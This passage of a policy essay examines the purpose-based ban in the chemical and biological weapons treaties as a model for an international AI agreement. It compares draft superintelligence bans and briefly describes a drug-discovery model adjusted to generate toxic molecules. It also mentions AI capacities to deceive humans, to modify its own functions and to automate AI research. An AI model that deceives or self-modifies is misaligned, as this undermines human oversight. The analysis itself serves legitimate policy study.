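# Banning AI work by its purpose: the general purpose criterion as a model for an AI agreement

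## Three ways to write a ban, and how the purpose-based one arose

The general purpose criterion is the central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It bans toxic chemicals and disease agents unless the holder keeps them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same chemical can therefore be lawful in a factory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Lawyers call materials with both lawful and prohibited uses dual-use. Much AI work is also dual-use, and anyone drafting an international agreement to restrict it must decide whether to ban particular systems, systems above a certain size, or work done for certain purposes.

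Chlorine illustrates the difficulty of banning chemical weapons by listing substances. Waterworks use it to kill bacteria, and the chemical industry uses it to make plastics and medicines. In April 1915 the German army released it against enemy trenches, and The Trench's history *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* says gas then became a daily occurrence at the front until the armistice. Putting chlorine on the list would deprive cities of a means of cleaning their water, but omitting it would let an army legally fill cylinders with it.

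Many other chemicals raise the same problem. Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* reproduces a table of 21 industrial chemicals that a British, American and Canadian task force rated as high hazards in 1998. The table includes phosgene, another gas used in the First World War, but also ammonia, formaldehyde and sulphuric acid. A successor group concluded in 2003 that a proper risk assessment would have to cover about 5,000 chemicals.

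### Objects, thresholds and purposes

An object-based prohibition bans anything that fits a description, whatever its owner intends. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* summarises one example, a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans the use of any weapon that injures mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect. An investigator has to establish only that an army used such a weapon, not why. This kind of ban suits things without a civilian use, because banning them does not hinder legitimate work.

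A threshold rule bans an activity above a measured quantity. The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers, as The Trench notes. A navy could have carriers up to the limit, so any dispute would be about a measurement. But the number is only a proxy for the danger. A clever designer can get more fighting power out of the same tonnage, and the limit must then change or it will stop containing the danger.

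A purpose-based ban prohibits an activity or object according to its intended use. The leading example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, any chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. The convention's lists, called Schedules, identify chemicals for declaration and inspection but do not set the limits of the ban. Under a purpose-based ban, a waterworks may keep chlorine but a maker of gas shells may not. Such a ban also requires someone to find out what another government intends, which a ban based on a description or a measurement does not.

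### From a ban on use to a ban on purpose

Governments gradually turned to purpose-based bans, mostly because they could not make simpler ones work. In 1920 Britain raised the issue of poison gas with the League of Nations. The officers on the League's armaments commission replied that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Experts at the Washington conference reached a similar view in January 1922. They reported that several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses, so nobody could restrict the manufacture of any particular one.

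Delegates confronted the problem in Geneva in May 1925, at a conference on the arms trade. Senator Theodore Burton of the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording already referred to purpose, but the delegates had no method for applying it. The French delegate, Colonel Réquin, wanted a definition that would separate chemicals useful only in peace from those also useful in war, but the technical committee could not supply one. Its rapporteur, General De Marinis, reported that, according to chemists and physiologists, every material of chemical warfare was in everyday industrial use. One of them, Professor Zanetti of Columbia University, warned that factories could switch to war production almost overnight.

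An export ban also faced the political objection that it would leave countries with a chemical industry free to arm themselves while cutting off countries that had to buy. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) presents these weeks as the discovery of the dual-use dilemma. The delegates responded by not restricting trade, and on 17 June 1925 they signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas and germs in war.

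The Protocol is barely a page long. As Zanders points out, it does not restrain development, production or stockpiling, and it binds its parties only towards one another. Many of them also reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. A ban on use doesn't need to refer to purpose, because releasing phosgene over a trench is clearly an attack. But most preparation looks like ordinary chemistry, so a ban on preparation has to distinguish between purposes.

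The League's Disarmament Conference took up the question of preparation for chemical warfare in 1932. *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that a special committee of the conference began from the principle that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". In October the committee's chairman argued that states could ban by name the gases that had no peaceful use, though no list of them would ever be complete. For chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, he proposed a ban on making or storing them with the intention of using them in war, on the ground that the wrong lay in the intention and not in the substance.

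The discussion then turned to chlorine, since an army might want cylinders of it for disinfection. The chairman suggested asking each state how much its forces needed to keep. That summer, Norway had already proposed limiting states' production of dual-use chemicals to commercial requirements. Both ideas are early versions of the types-and-quantities test, which checks whether the type and amount of a material fit the lawful purpose claimed for it.

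The committee's second report, which the conference's steering body discussed in January 1933, was more pessimistic. The committee thought any list of war gases would soon need amending, either because chemists had found new poisons or because industry had found a peaceful use for an old one. Looking at raw materials or stocks did not solve the problem. The British delegate observed that ordinary alcohol was a starting point for antifreeze and also, some steps later, for mustard gas. The French delegate said that Argentine ranchers bathed their cattle in arsenic to kill ticks, and that no one could fix a proper stock of arsenic in advance because the number of ticks depended on the weather.

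After months of trying to design a purpose-based ban, the committee also rejected intention as a test. It held that an intention to use chemicals in war was "not susceptible of proof", and that nobody could deduce it with certainty from a government's role in the industry, the volume of output or abnormal stocks. This remains the most serious objection to a purpose-based ban.

Diplomats wrote the clause anyway, in the draft disarmament convention that Britain submitted on 16 March 1933. The draft prohibited chemicals suited only to war, apart from small amounts for research and protection. It prohibited chemicals with both military and peaceful uses when someone made, traded or held them "with intent to use them" as forbidden weapons. On 30 May the American delegate said that he did not see how to adopt legislation based on intent, and asked whether the conference needed the whole article.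 The conference still accepted the draft as the basis of a future treaty. Germany left the League in October, and the conference never concluded the treaty.

The Trench dates the first complete statement of the general purpose criterion to this British draft treaty. The draft does seem to contain the idea, but calling its wording complete seems a little generous. It has no test of quantity for dual-use chemicals, and it leaves such a chemical lawful until someone shows bad intent, whereas the later conventions start with a ban and exempt lawful purposes.

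The missing quantity test appeared in the 1947 peace treaties with Italy, Finland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which limited those countries' armaments. According to a footnote in SIPRI, the treaties counted poisons as war material if they were intended for war, or if a country manufactured them "in excess of civilian requirements".

### Agents nobody had invented yet

Britain revived the approach in August 1968, this time only for germ weapons. It conceded in its working paper that verification in the usual sense was impossible, because doctors and vets needed the same organisms a weapons programme would use, and anyone could grow them quickly in makeshift facilities. It suggested several wordings for a production ban. The ban could cover production on a scale with no independent peaceful justification, production for hostile purposes, or production in quantities that made no sense for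 a country that had promised never to use such weapons.

The British draft convention of July 1969 covered agents "of types and in quantities" that had no independent peaceful justification. The Netherlands then wanted to remove both "independent" and "peaceful". Britain dropped "independent" but kept "peaceful" because it feared that the narrower Dutch phrase, which referred to protective purposes, would rule out legitimate work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the formula with small changes.

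In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival draft that banned chemical and biological "weapons" without defining the word by purpose. Britain and the United States objected that a state could then keep producing the agents as long as it did not load them into munitions. The Americans added that an army could cause casualties by releasing some industrial chemicals straight from their ordinary containers. A ban on weapons as a class of objects would not have covered a cylinder of chlorine used in this way.

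The larger attraction of a purpose clause was that it does not go out of date. By the 1960s, the terms of the Geneva Protocol were becoming outdated. Malta's delegate told the United Nations in 1967 that the chemical agents of modern war were not necessarily gases or liquids, and that the word "bacteriological" covered relatively few of the organisms that an attacker might use. Britain made the same criticism of "bacteriological" in its 1968 paper. A list of banned agents drawn up that year would also have become outdated, but a rule that bans any agent without a peaceful justification covers new agents as soon as they are made.

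Negotiations on a chemical treaty took another twenty years. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the working text as it stood at the end of 1989. It included both halves of the rule, called the "general purpose criterion" and the "quantity criterion". Bernauer gives binary weapons, in which two chemicals mix in flight to form the poison, as a case where the first criterion would matter. Negotiators had listed the ingredients then in use, but he suggests that future ones might be less toxic, and might even be common commercial products that no treaty could ban altogether. Whether a state could hold them would then depend on its purpose.

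The finished convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. In 2003 its scientific advisory board, quoted by Pearson, credited the definition's breadth with covering warfare agents "as yet undisclosed or undiscovered". The board was judging in hindsight, but its view agrees with what the League's chemists had said about lists seventy years earlier.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the parameters with a program that feeds the model a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. This process is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP for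 each parameter, multiplied by the number of words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. A drafter who wanted a threshold rule for AI would probably start with the FLOP count.

A general-purpose model is trained to do many kinds of task. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data or goals, and it usually takes a small fraction of the original computation. A hospital might fine-tune a model to sort patient notes, while a criminal might fine-tune the same model to help break into the hospital's network. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some proposed treaties aim to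 prevent anyone from building it, though definitions vary between draft laws.

General-purpose models resemble chlorine in that a description of one does not show what its owner will do with it. A list of forbidden models or training methods would also go out of date at least as fast as a list of forbidden gases. The comparison is weaker on quantity. An inspector can compare ten tonnes of chlorine with a town's needs, but a single model can serve many purposes, good and bad, and its owner can copy it. The question is whether states could still write an international AI agreement modelled on the general purpose criterion, banning some work for its intended purpose and leaving the rest lawful, and how anyone would tell banned work from lawful work.

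## How the chemical and biological weapons treaties sort lawful from unlawful work

The Biological Weapons Convention sets out its test in a single article, Article I, which is quoted on UNODA's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*. States undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain certain things. The words "never in any circumstances" rule out retaliation in kind, a right many governments had kept under the Geneva Protocol. The article covers the steps before an attack, from development to stockpiling, and omits use because the Protocol had already banned it. It also omits research, so a scientist may study anthrax, but it does not define when study becomes development.

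The ban applies first to germs and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, such as the ricin in castor beans, but chemists can make some toxins without the organism. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reads the phrase as covering both natural and synthetic toxins.

The next words limit the ban to agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker can justify keeping a culture of anthrax, but would struggle to justify a tonne of dried spores. A brewery could not justify any anthrax. This part of the article doesn't mention intent, so the test is whether lawful work could explain what someone has.

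### The chemical test in four steps

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the job between two articles. Article I bans developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons. As Robinson and Meselson (1993), in *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarise it, the article also bans military preparations to use them and helping anyone else to break the rules. Article II then defines a chemical weapon, and the general purpose criterion is in that definition. For chemicals, the definition works as a series of questions:

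1. Is the substance a toxic chemical or a precursor? A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently. A precursor is any reactant that goes into making one, at any stage. If the substance is neither, it is not a chemical weapon and the test stops.
2. What does the holder intend it for?
3. Is that purpose permitted? The convention allows peaceful purposes such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical held for anything else is a chemical weapon.
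4. Do the type and quantity fit the purpose? If either does not, the substance is a chemical weapon, even if the purpose is lawful.

The opening question excludes chemicals that harm only plants but very little else, because so many industrial chemicals are toxic or react to make something toxic. Most cases therefore depend on the questions about purpose. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, the convention never defines a "chemical weapons purpose". It defines only the purposes it does not prohibit, so the ban needs no amendment to cover a hostile use that nobody foresaw in 1993. The OPCW calls the check on type and quantity the "Principle of Consistency".

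Whether a stock of chlorine is lawful depends on who owns it and how much they have. A waterworks that treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds two grams of chlorine to each cubic metre uses 100 kilograms a day, or about three tonnes a month. A laboratory that tests gas-mask filters also holds chlorine, and so does a militia that plans to release it in a town. The largest of these examples is the attack near Ypres on 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS).

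| Owner and purpose | 1 kilogram | 3 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks, disinfecting water | Lawful: about 15 minutes' supply | Lawful: a month's supply | More than four years' supply: a chemical weapon unless some other lawful use explains it |
| Laboratory, testing filters | Lawful | Far more than the tests need: a chemical weapon unless some other lawful use explains it | Chemical weapon |
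| Militia, attacking a town | Chemical weapon | Chemical weapon | Chemical weapon |

The militia's chlorine is unlawful in any amount because its purpose is prohibited. The other two owners have permitted purposes, so whether their chlorine is lawful depends on how much they hold. No quantity of chlorine is suspicious in itself, since a large plastics factory might use 160 tonnes in a few days. The type of chemical can also be enough to make a holding unlawful. The waterworks could not justify even a kilogram of mustard gas by a need to clean water.

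The exemption holds only "as long as" the types and quantities fit the purpose, so under a strict reading, a waterworks manager who ordered far too much chlorine would be holding a chemical weapon, even without wishing anyone harm. Governments seem unlikely to treat an ordering mistake that way, but the strictness is useful. The League of Nations committee had rejected intention as a test because nobody could prove it. Under the convention, an inspector can compare the stock with what the claimed purpose would need. An excessive stock is evidence of intention, but it is also a breach in itself, so nobody has to prove the intention.

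A stock far too large for permitted uses is strong evidence of a violation, but a stock of the right size doesn't prove compliance, because a government could buy a reasonable amount of chlorine for its waterworks and later put it into shells. Quantity is also a weaker guide for germs than for chemicals, because germs multiply. A laboratory could hold a few vials for vaccine research, well within any reasonable limit, and grow a large stock from them whenever it chose.

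### Shells, sprayers and factories

Both treaties judge delivery devices differently from the chemicals, germs and toxins they deliver. The biological treaty, as printed by the National Academies Press, bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The chemical treaty bans munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. Neither treaty sets a permitted quantity for these objects, and the chemical treaty does not exempt them for a good purpose.

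Article II also says that the parts of its definition apply "together or separately", so an empty artillery shell built to carry sarin, a nerve agent, is a chemical weapon before anyone fills it, whatever its owner says about plans for it. An ordinary crop sprayer is not one, because its maker designed it for farms. If someone loads the sprayer with sarin to attack a village, the sarin is a chemical weapon because of its purpose, but the sprayer still isn't. The OPCW's guide uses a broader definition, which counts "items with peaceful civilian uses" as chemical weapons when someone uses or intends them as such. This seems to extend to equipment a rule that the treaty applies only to chemicals.

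The different treatment makes sense because a shell with a chamber for liquid agent and a small charge to scatter it has no plausible civilian use. An inspector can tell its purpose from its parts. Chlorine has no such features, so an inspector has to look at who owns it and how much they have.

The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility combines all the methods, using a list, a purpose and a measured threshold. The definition, as reproduced by the OPCW, includes equipment designed, built or used since the start of 1946 for the final stage of making a chemical on the strictest list. It also covers plants making an unlisted chemical, if the chemical could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use in the country above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt.

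### What the lists are for

States use the convention's Schedules to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine where to go. Robinson and Meselson count 14 families of chemicals and 29 individual chemicals on the original lists, compared with the "many millions" of known toxic chemicals and precursors that the treaty covers. Negotiators chose the entries by history and risk. Under the guidelines for Schedule 1, reprinted by the OPCW (2019), the criteria are whether anyone has developed, made, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty.

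Schedule 1 lists the main nerve and mustard agents, which have almost no civilian use. Even for permitted purposes, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and any production above ten kilograms a year must take place at a single small facility that the OPCW monitors closely. The dual-use chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have no production limits. Factories must report a Schedule 2 chemical once the amount they handle in a year reaches a threshold, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. They become liable to routine inspection at ten times that threshold. For Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, the thresholds are 30 tonnes for reporting and 200 tonnes for inspection.

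These numbers determine what a factory must report, but whether its work is lawful depends on the purpose. Phosgene, for example, is in Schedule 3. A factory that makes 25 tonnes of it a year for plastics is below the reporting level and has nothing to declare. A factory that makes the same amount for artillery shells is also below that level, but its entire output is a chemical weapon. A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes a year for plastics must declare it and admit inspectors, even though its work is lawful.

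Plants that make only unlisted chemicals must generally declare themselves too if they produce more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. But the OPCW's limit on routine visits to these plants and the Schedule 3 plants combined is between three and 20 a year in any one country. Chlorine, the first poison gas of the First World War, is fully subject to the ban but almost free of international inspection. It is not an organic chemical, so a factory that makes only chlorine falls outside the declaration rule.

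The convention leaves the rest to national governments. Each state agrees to ensure that people under its jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Robinson and Meselson thought in 1993 that this might require governments to keep a general watch on unlisted chemicals. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives chlorine as an example of a chemical that needs this attention, and suggests export controls, reporting rules, codes of practice and measures against theft or diversion.

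### A ban wider than its enforcement

Graham Pearson, a British specialist on the treaties, argued that governments were neglecting this broader duty. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) reports on a NATO workshop in Bratislava where 41 people from 16 countries, many of them national officials responsible for the convention, discussed its first five years. Pearson records "an unfortunate trend towards the narrowing of the scope" of the treaty. In his view, the lists "were never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive", and it was wrong to think the law did not cover unlisted agents such as the novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents.

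Pearson was concerned that a government that wrote only the listed chemicals into its statutes might meet its reporting duties and still have no offence to charge someone with if they bought an unlisted poison for an attack. He wanted every state to legislate the general purpose criterion itself, so that no country became a safe haven for suppliers to terrorists. His 2006 paper cites a memorandum to a British parliamentary committee by Julian Perry Robinson, the Sussex University scholar who wrote the 1993 summary with Matthew Meselson, and quotes the view that the criterion is "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty". Britain's authority for the convention had said in its 1999 annual report that national authorities needed to consider the matter further.

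Pearson described the workshop report as his personal assessment, and it gives no count of countries whose laws stopped at the lists. But the misunderstanding that worried him has lasted. A recent chemistry article, *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, states that the convention does not cover all toxic chemicals, giving chlorine as an example. It adds that the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical solely to harm people. This is closer to the truth but still treats the lists as the main ban and purpose as a supplement, whereas Article II bases the main ban on purpose. If specialists can make this mistake about a treaty in force since 1997, legislators copying its annexes into national law could make it too.

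### Chemicals designed with AI

AI makes the difference between the ban and the lists matter more. In March 2026, after a year of work, a 15-member working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published its findings as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that AI tools already help chemists propose molecules with chosen properties, predict how toxic they are and plan how to make them, and that the same tools could reduce the skill and time needed to design a poison.

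The group cites a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model. The adjusted model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known warfare agents. The group also says that thousands of chemical relatives of those agents may be about as lethal yet "fall outside current control parameters". AI might also find ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients, which would expose "blind spots" in inspection.

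The ban still covers AI-designed poisons. Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so it applies whether a chemist or a program designed the molecule. The new relatives fall outside only the "control parameters" of the Schedules. On an OPCW poster about AI, the general purpose criterion appears beside the note on the technology. The novichoks are a precedent. States added them to Schedule 1 only in 2020, but making them for use as weapons had been illegal for every party since the convention took effect.

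The harder case is a molecule that exists only as a design. A file describing a nerve agent is not a toxic chemical, but Article I also bans the development of chemical weapons. It would be strange if a government could lawfully run an AI program to invent nerve agents for its army as long as nobody made them, so the natural reading is that such work is already development. Urbina's team produced its list for research, which is a permitted purpose, but a weapons laboratory could produce an identical one. The types-and-quantities test is almost no help at that stage, because no chemical exists yet. The AI program itself is probably not a chemical weapon on any reading, because the equipment clause covers only equipment for use with munitions.

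For other evidence of purpose, the working group recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs. It suggests unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms, sensitive requests sent through anonymous connections, and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". It also discusses having suppliers check users' identities and their stated reasons for wanting the tools. This evidence would be weaker than what an inspector can learn by weighing chemicals, since a query log records what someone asked but gives only a hint of why, and a program running on a private computer may leave no log with anyone else.

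The OPCW would also depend on others to collect this evidence. The working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it could contribute to technical standards. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, complains that the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to disclose its safety tests or to consult it before releasing a model. The OPCW cannot directly compel a chlorine factory to do anything either, because the convention binds governments, which must then control the people and firms under their jurisdiction. A government could rely on that duty to demand records from an AI company whose product was helping someone make a poison. It is less clear that the duty covers tests of what a model might do, before anyone has tried to make anything.

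## What a purpose clause for AI would say

Under the chemical clause, an inspector has to establish what chemicals someone holds, what they intend to use them for, and whether the types and quantities fit that purpose. An equivalent clause for AI would need a counterpart to each of these.

A model is the closest match for the toxic chemical. People can store it and hand it over like a stock of phosgene, and they can also copy it. But the convention also covers production and development. The counterpart of production is the training run, which happens at a particular time and place and ends with a model. The counterpart of development is research, such as work on a more efficient training method. If the clause covered only finished models, a government could work towards a forbidden model for years without breaking the treaty until the model was finished.

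The convention's first test is whether a substance is toxic or an ingredient of something toxic. AI has no equally simple test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from ASI, and they concede that the definition may be too broad, since it might include a spellchecker. This is less of a problem than it seems if the ban is based on purpose. The chemical convention covers household bleach, for example, but people may still clean a bathroom with it because that is a lawful purpose.

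A chemical's type corresponds to what a model can do. A weather-forecasting company would struggle to explain why it had a model that plans break-ins. Capabilities are harder to identify than chemicals, though. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) suggests testing what a model can accomplish, not only what it knows. An examiner would ask it to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, since a model may be able to describe a nerve agent without being able to do either. For hacking, the examiner would measure how quickly the model broke into deliberately flawed software. These tests would suit specialised models, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of things that its developer never planned to sell. A strict reading of the type test would therefore outlaw nearly all general-purpose models, and a loose reading would outlaw none.

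Quantity would have to mean the computing power and data used to train the model. Suppose a drug company trains a model with 10 million parameters on 10 billion fragments of chemical text. At six FLOP per parameter per fragment, that takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If an inspector found that the company had used 10²⁴, more than a million times as much, he could reasonably ask what the rest was for. But training an assistant with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer who used ten times as much could truthfully answer that customers wanted a better assistant, since there is no obvious point at which an assistant is good enough.

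Data may be a better clue to a model's purpose than computing power. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin, called Zhousidun, for training a model to pick out radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A civilian business would probably have no need for it.

A drafter cannot simply copy the banned purpose from the chemical convention. That convention permits peaceful purposes in general, so the same wording would allow a company to pursue ASI in the hope of curing cancer. A drafter who is worried about ASI therefore has to name it as a banned purpose.

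### A specimen clause and four cases

As an illustration, an AI clause on the chemical pattern might read as follows. No government has proposed this wording.

> 1. Each Party undertakes never to carry out prohibited AI work, or to help anyone else do so.
> 2. Prohibited AI work means developing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using an AI model, except for purposes other than:
>    (a) designing or making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
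>    (b) breaking into or damaging computer systems without their owners' consent;
>    (c) creating artificial superintelligence.
> 3. Developing a model includes training it and doing research towards it.
> 4. The exception applies only as long as the model's capabilities, and the computing power and data behind it, fit the purpose its holder claims.

A drug company might train a model to predict which molecules are toxic, so that its chemists can discard them early. This purpose is lawful, and it requires the model to predict toxicity. Urbina's team adjusted such a model for research so that it looked for the most poisonous molecules. If an employee did the same to make a weapon, the work would be prohibited, even though the file had barely changed. The convention handles chlorine in much the same way, but adjusting a model uses up no material and leaves no empty cylinders, so an inspector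 has less to find.

The security contractor is a harder case. Its model searches software for flaws so that clients can fix them. To prove that a flaw is real, the model often has to write a working attack, so even an honest defender needs the dangerous capability. If the contractor then sells the same model to a gang, or to a spy agency that wants to read another government's email, only the purpose changes. An investigator would have to check the contracts and whether the system's owner had agreed to the test. Governments with their own hacking units would probably also fight to weaken paragraph 2(b).

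The clause would barely restrict the commercial assistant, because almost any capability and any amount of computing power would look normal in a general-purpose model. The developer may also have two purposes at once. Scher and colleagues report that many AI laboratories openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The assistant may be both this year's product and a step towards that aim. The convention seldom has to deal with mixed purposes, because a kilogram of chlorine goes either to the waterworks or into a shell. Paragraph 2 of the specimen would need a further rule on which purpose prevails.

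A programme to automate AI research might have a modest purpose, such as saving engineers' time. The paragraphs on weapons and hacking would not cover it. Whether it counts as an attempt to create ASI depends on what its managers intend, and they may sincerely have no view. But Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems doing the research produce far more capable ones within months or a few years. The early part of such a loop may already be visible. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A programme like this could produce what paragraph 2(c) forbids without anyone intending it.

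### What the existing drafts prohibit

Campaigners and legislators have already written several bans on ASI, and most rely on purpose less than the specimen does.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, names the Chemical Weapons Convention among the draft's models but leaves out the Convention's central rule, the general purpose criterion. Article II of the draft sets a threshold rule, obliging states to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also sets an object-based rule, banning human-level AI and ASI for civilian and military purposes alike. The wording seems designed to stop anyone from justifying a system by its civilian purpose, as a holder of chemicals can under the Convention.

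Article I of the MIRI draft combines several kinds of ban. Each party promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This ban is mainly object-based, because it depends on what the system could do, whatever its maker wants. The words "seek to" add a purpose-based element, because seeking to build something implies intent. The parties also promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". This promise depends on the effect of the work, so an innocent aim would not excuse it. Later articles add FLOP limits and an assumption that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is aiming at ASI.

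The British bill comes closest to a purpose-based ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The introduced bill's definition of artificial superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches ControlAI's draft except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, as Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

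Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop" an ASI system, or to facilitate its development. The prosecutor has to show that the purpose of the work was to develop ASI, but not that the accused wished to do harm. The clause expressly rules out the defence that the accused intended to produce benefits, and the defence that the work was a sideline to research with some other purpose. Acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing ASI is also a crime under the clause. A person is reckless if the risk was substantial and they ignored it, or carried on where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

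Clause 14 of the draft prohibits automated research as an "accelerant", which clause 6 defines as a technological or scientific *objective*. For automated research, the objective is to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The ban therefore still depends on purpose, but the purpose is much closer to the daily work, and a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted ASI. However, a system lacks material autonomy if a person specifies or approves its aims, designs and methods before each material stage. A laboratory could try to avoid the ban by hiring people to approve each stage, and a court would then have to decide whether their approval was real.

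Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The ban is object-based, but there is also a threshold rule, a temporary pause on systems above 10²⁵ operations. Their summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, referred to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. A ban on matching people would outlaw human-level AI as well.

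The American bill also bans systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article opposing the bill. The article points out that the sponsors had described current models as able to automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw models already in use. This seems a fair criticism of the drafting, although the sponsors might accept the result. Violators face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, Cappelletti reports in *Sen.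 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations.

In chemistry, a precursor is an ingredient that is lawful to hold for a lawful purpose. In the American bill, a precursor is more like a sign that a system is getting close to ASI, and the owner's purpose does not excuse it. The four cases therefore have quite different outcomes under these texts. The table assumes that the assistant takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the two specialised models are small.

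| Case | MIRI draft | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill | 2023 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity model | Lawful | Probably lawful, since it cannot design a weapon independently | In doubt, because it might "uplift" weapons design | Lawful |
| Vulnerability finder | Lawful | An offence if the contractor sets out to make it better at breaking in unaided | Probably unlawful, since hacking ability is a listed trait | Lawful, unless it poses a severe security risk |
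| Commercial assistant | Unlawful | Depends on its skills and on the developer's care | On hold, and unlawful if it shows a listed trait | Unlawful |
| Automated AI research | Unlawful if it materially advances towards ASI | An offence, unless people approve each material stage | Unlawful once a system can do it | Lawful below the cap and below human level |

The security contractor has the most reason to prefer a purpose-based rule. Under ControlAI's draft, materially improving a model's ability to break into computers counts as help towards ASI, even if the contractor's clients asked for it, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

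### The case for judging AI by its use

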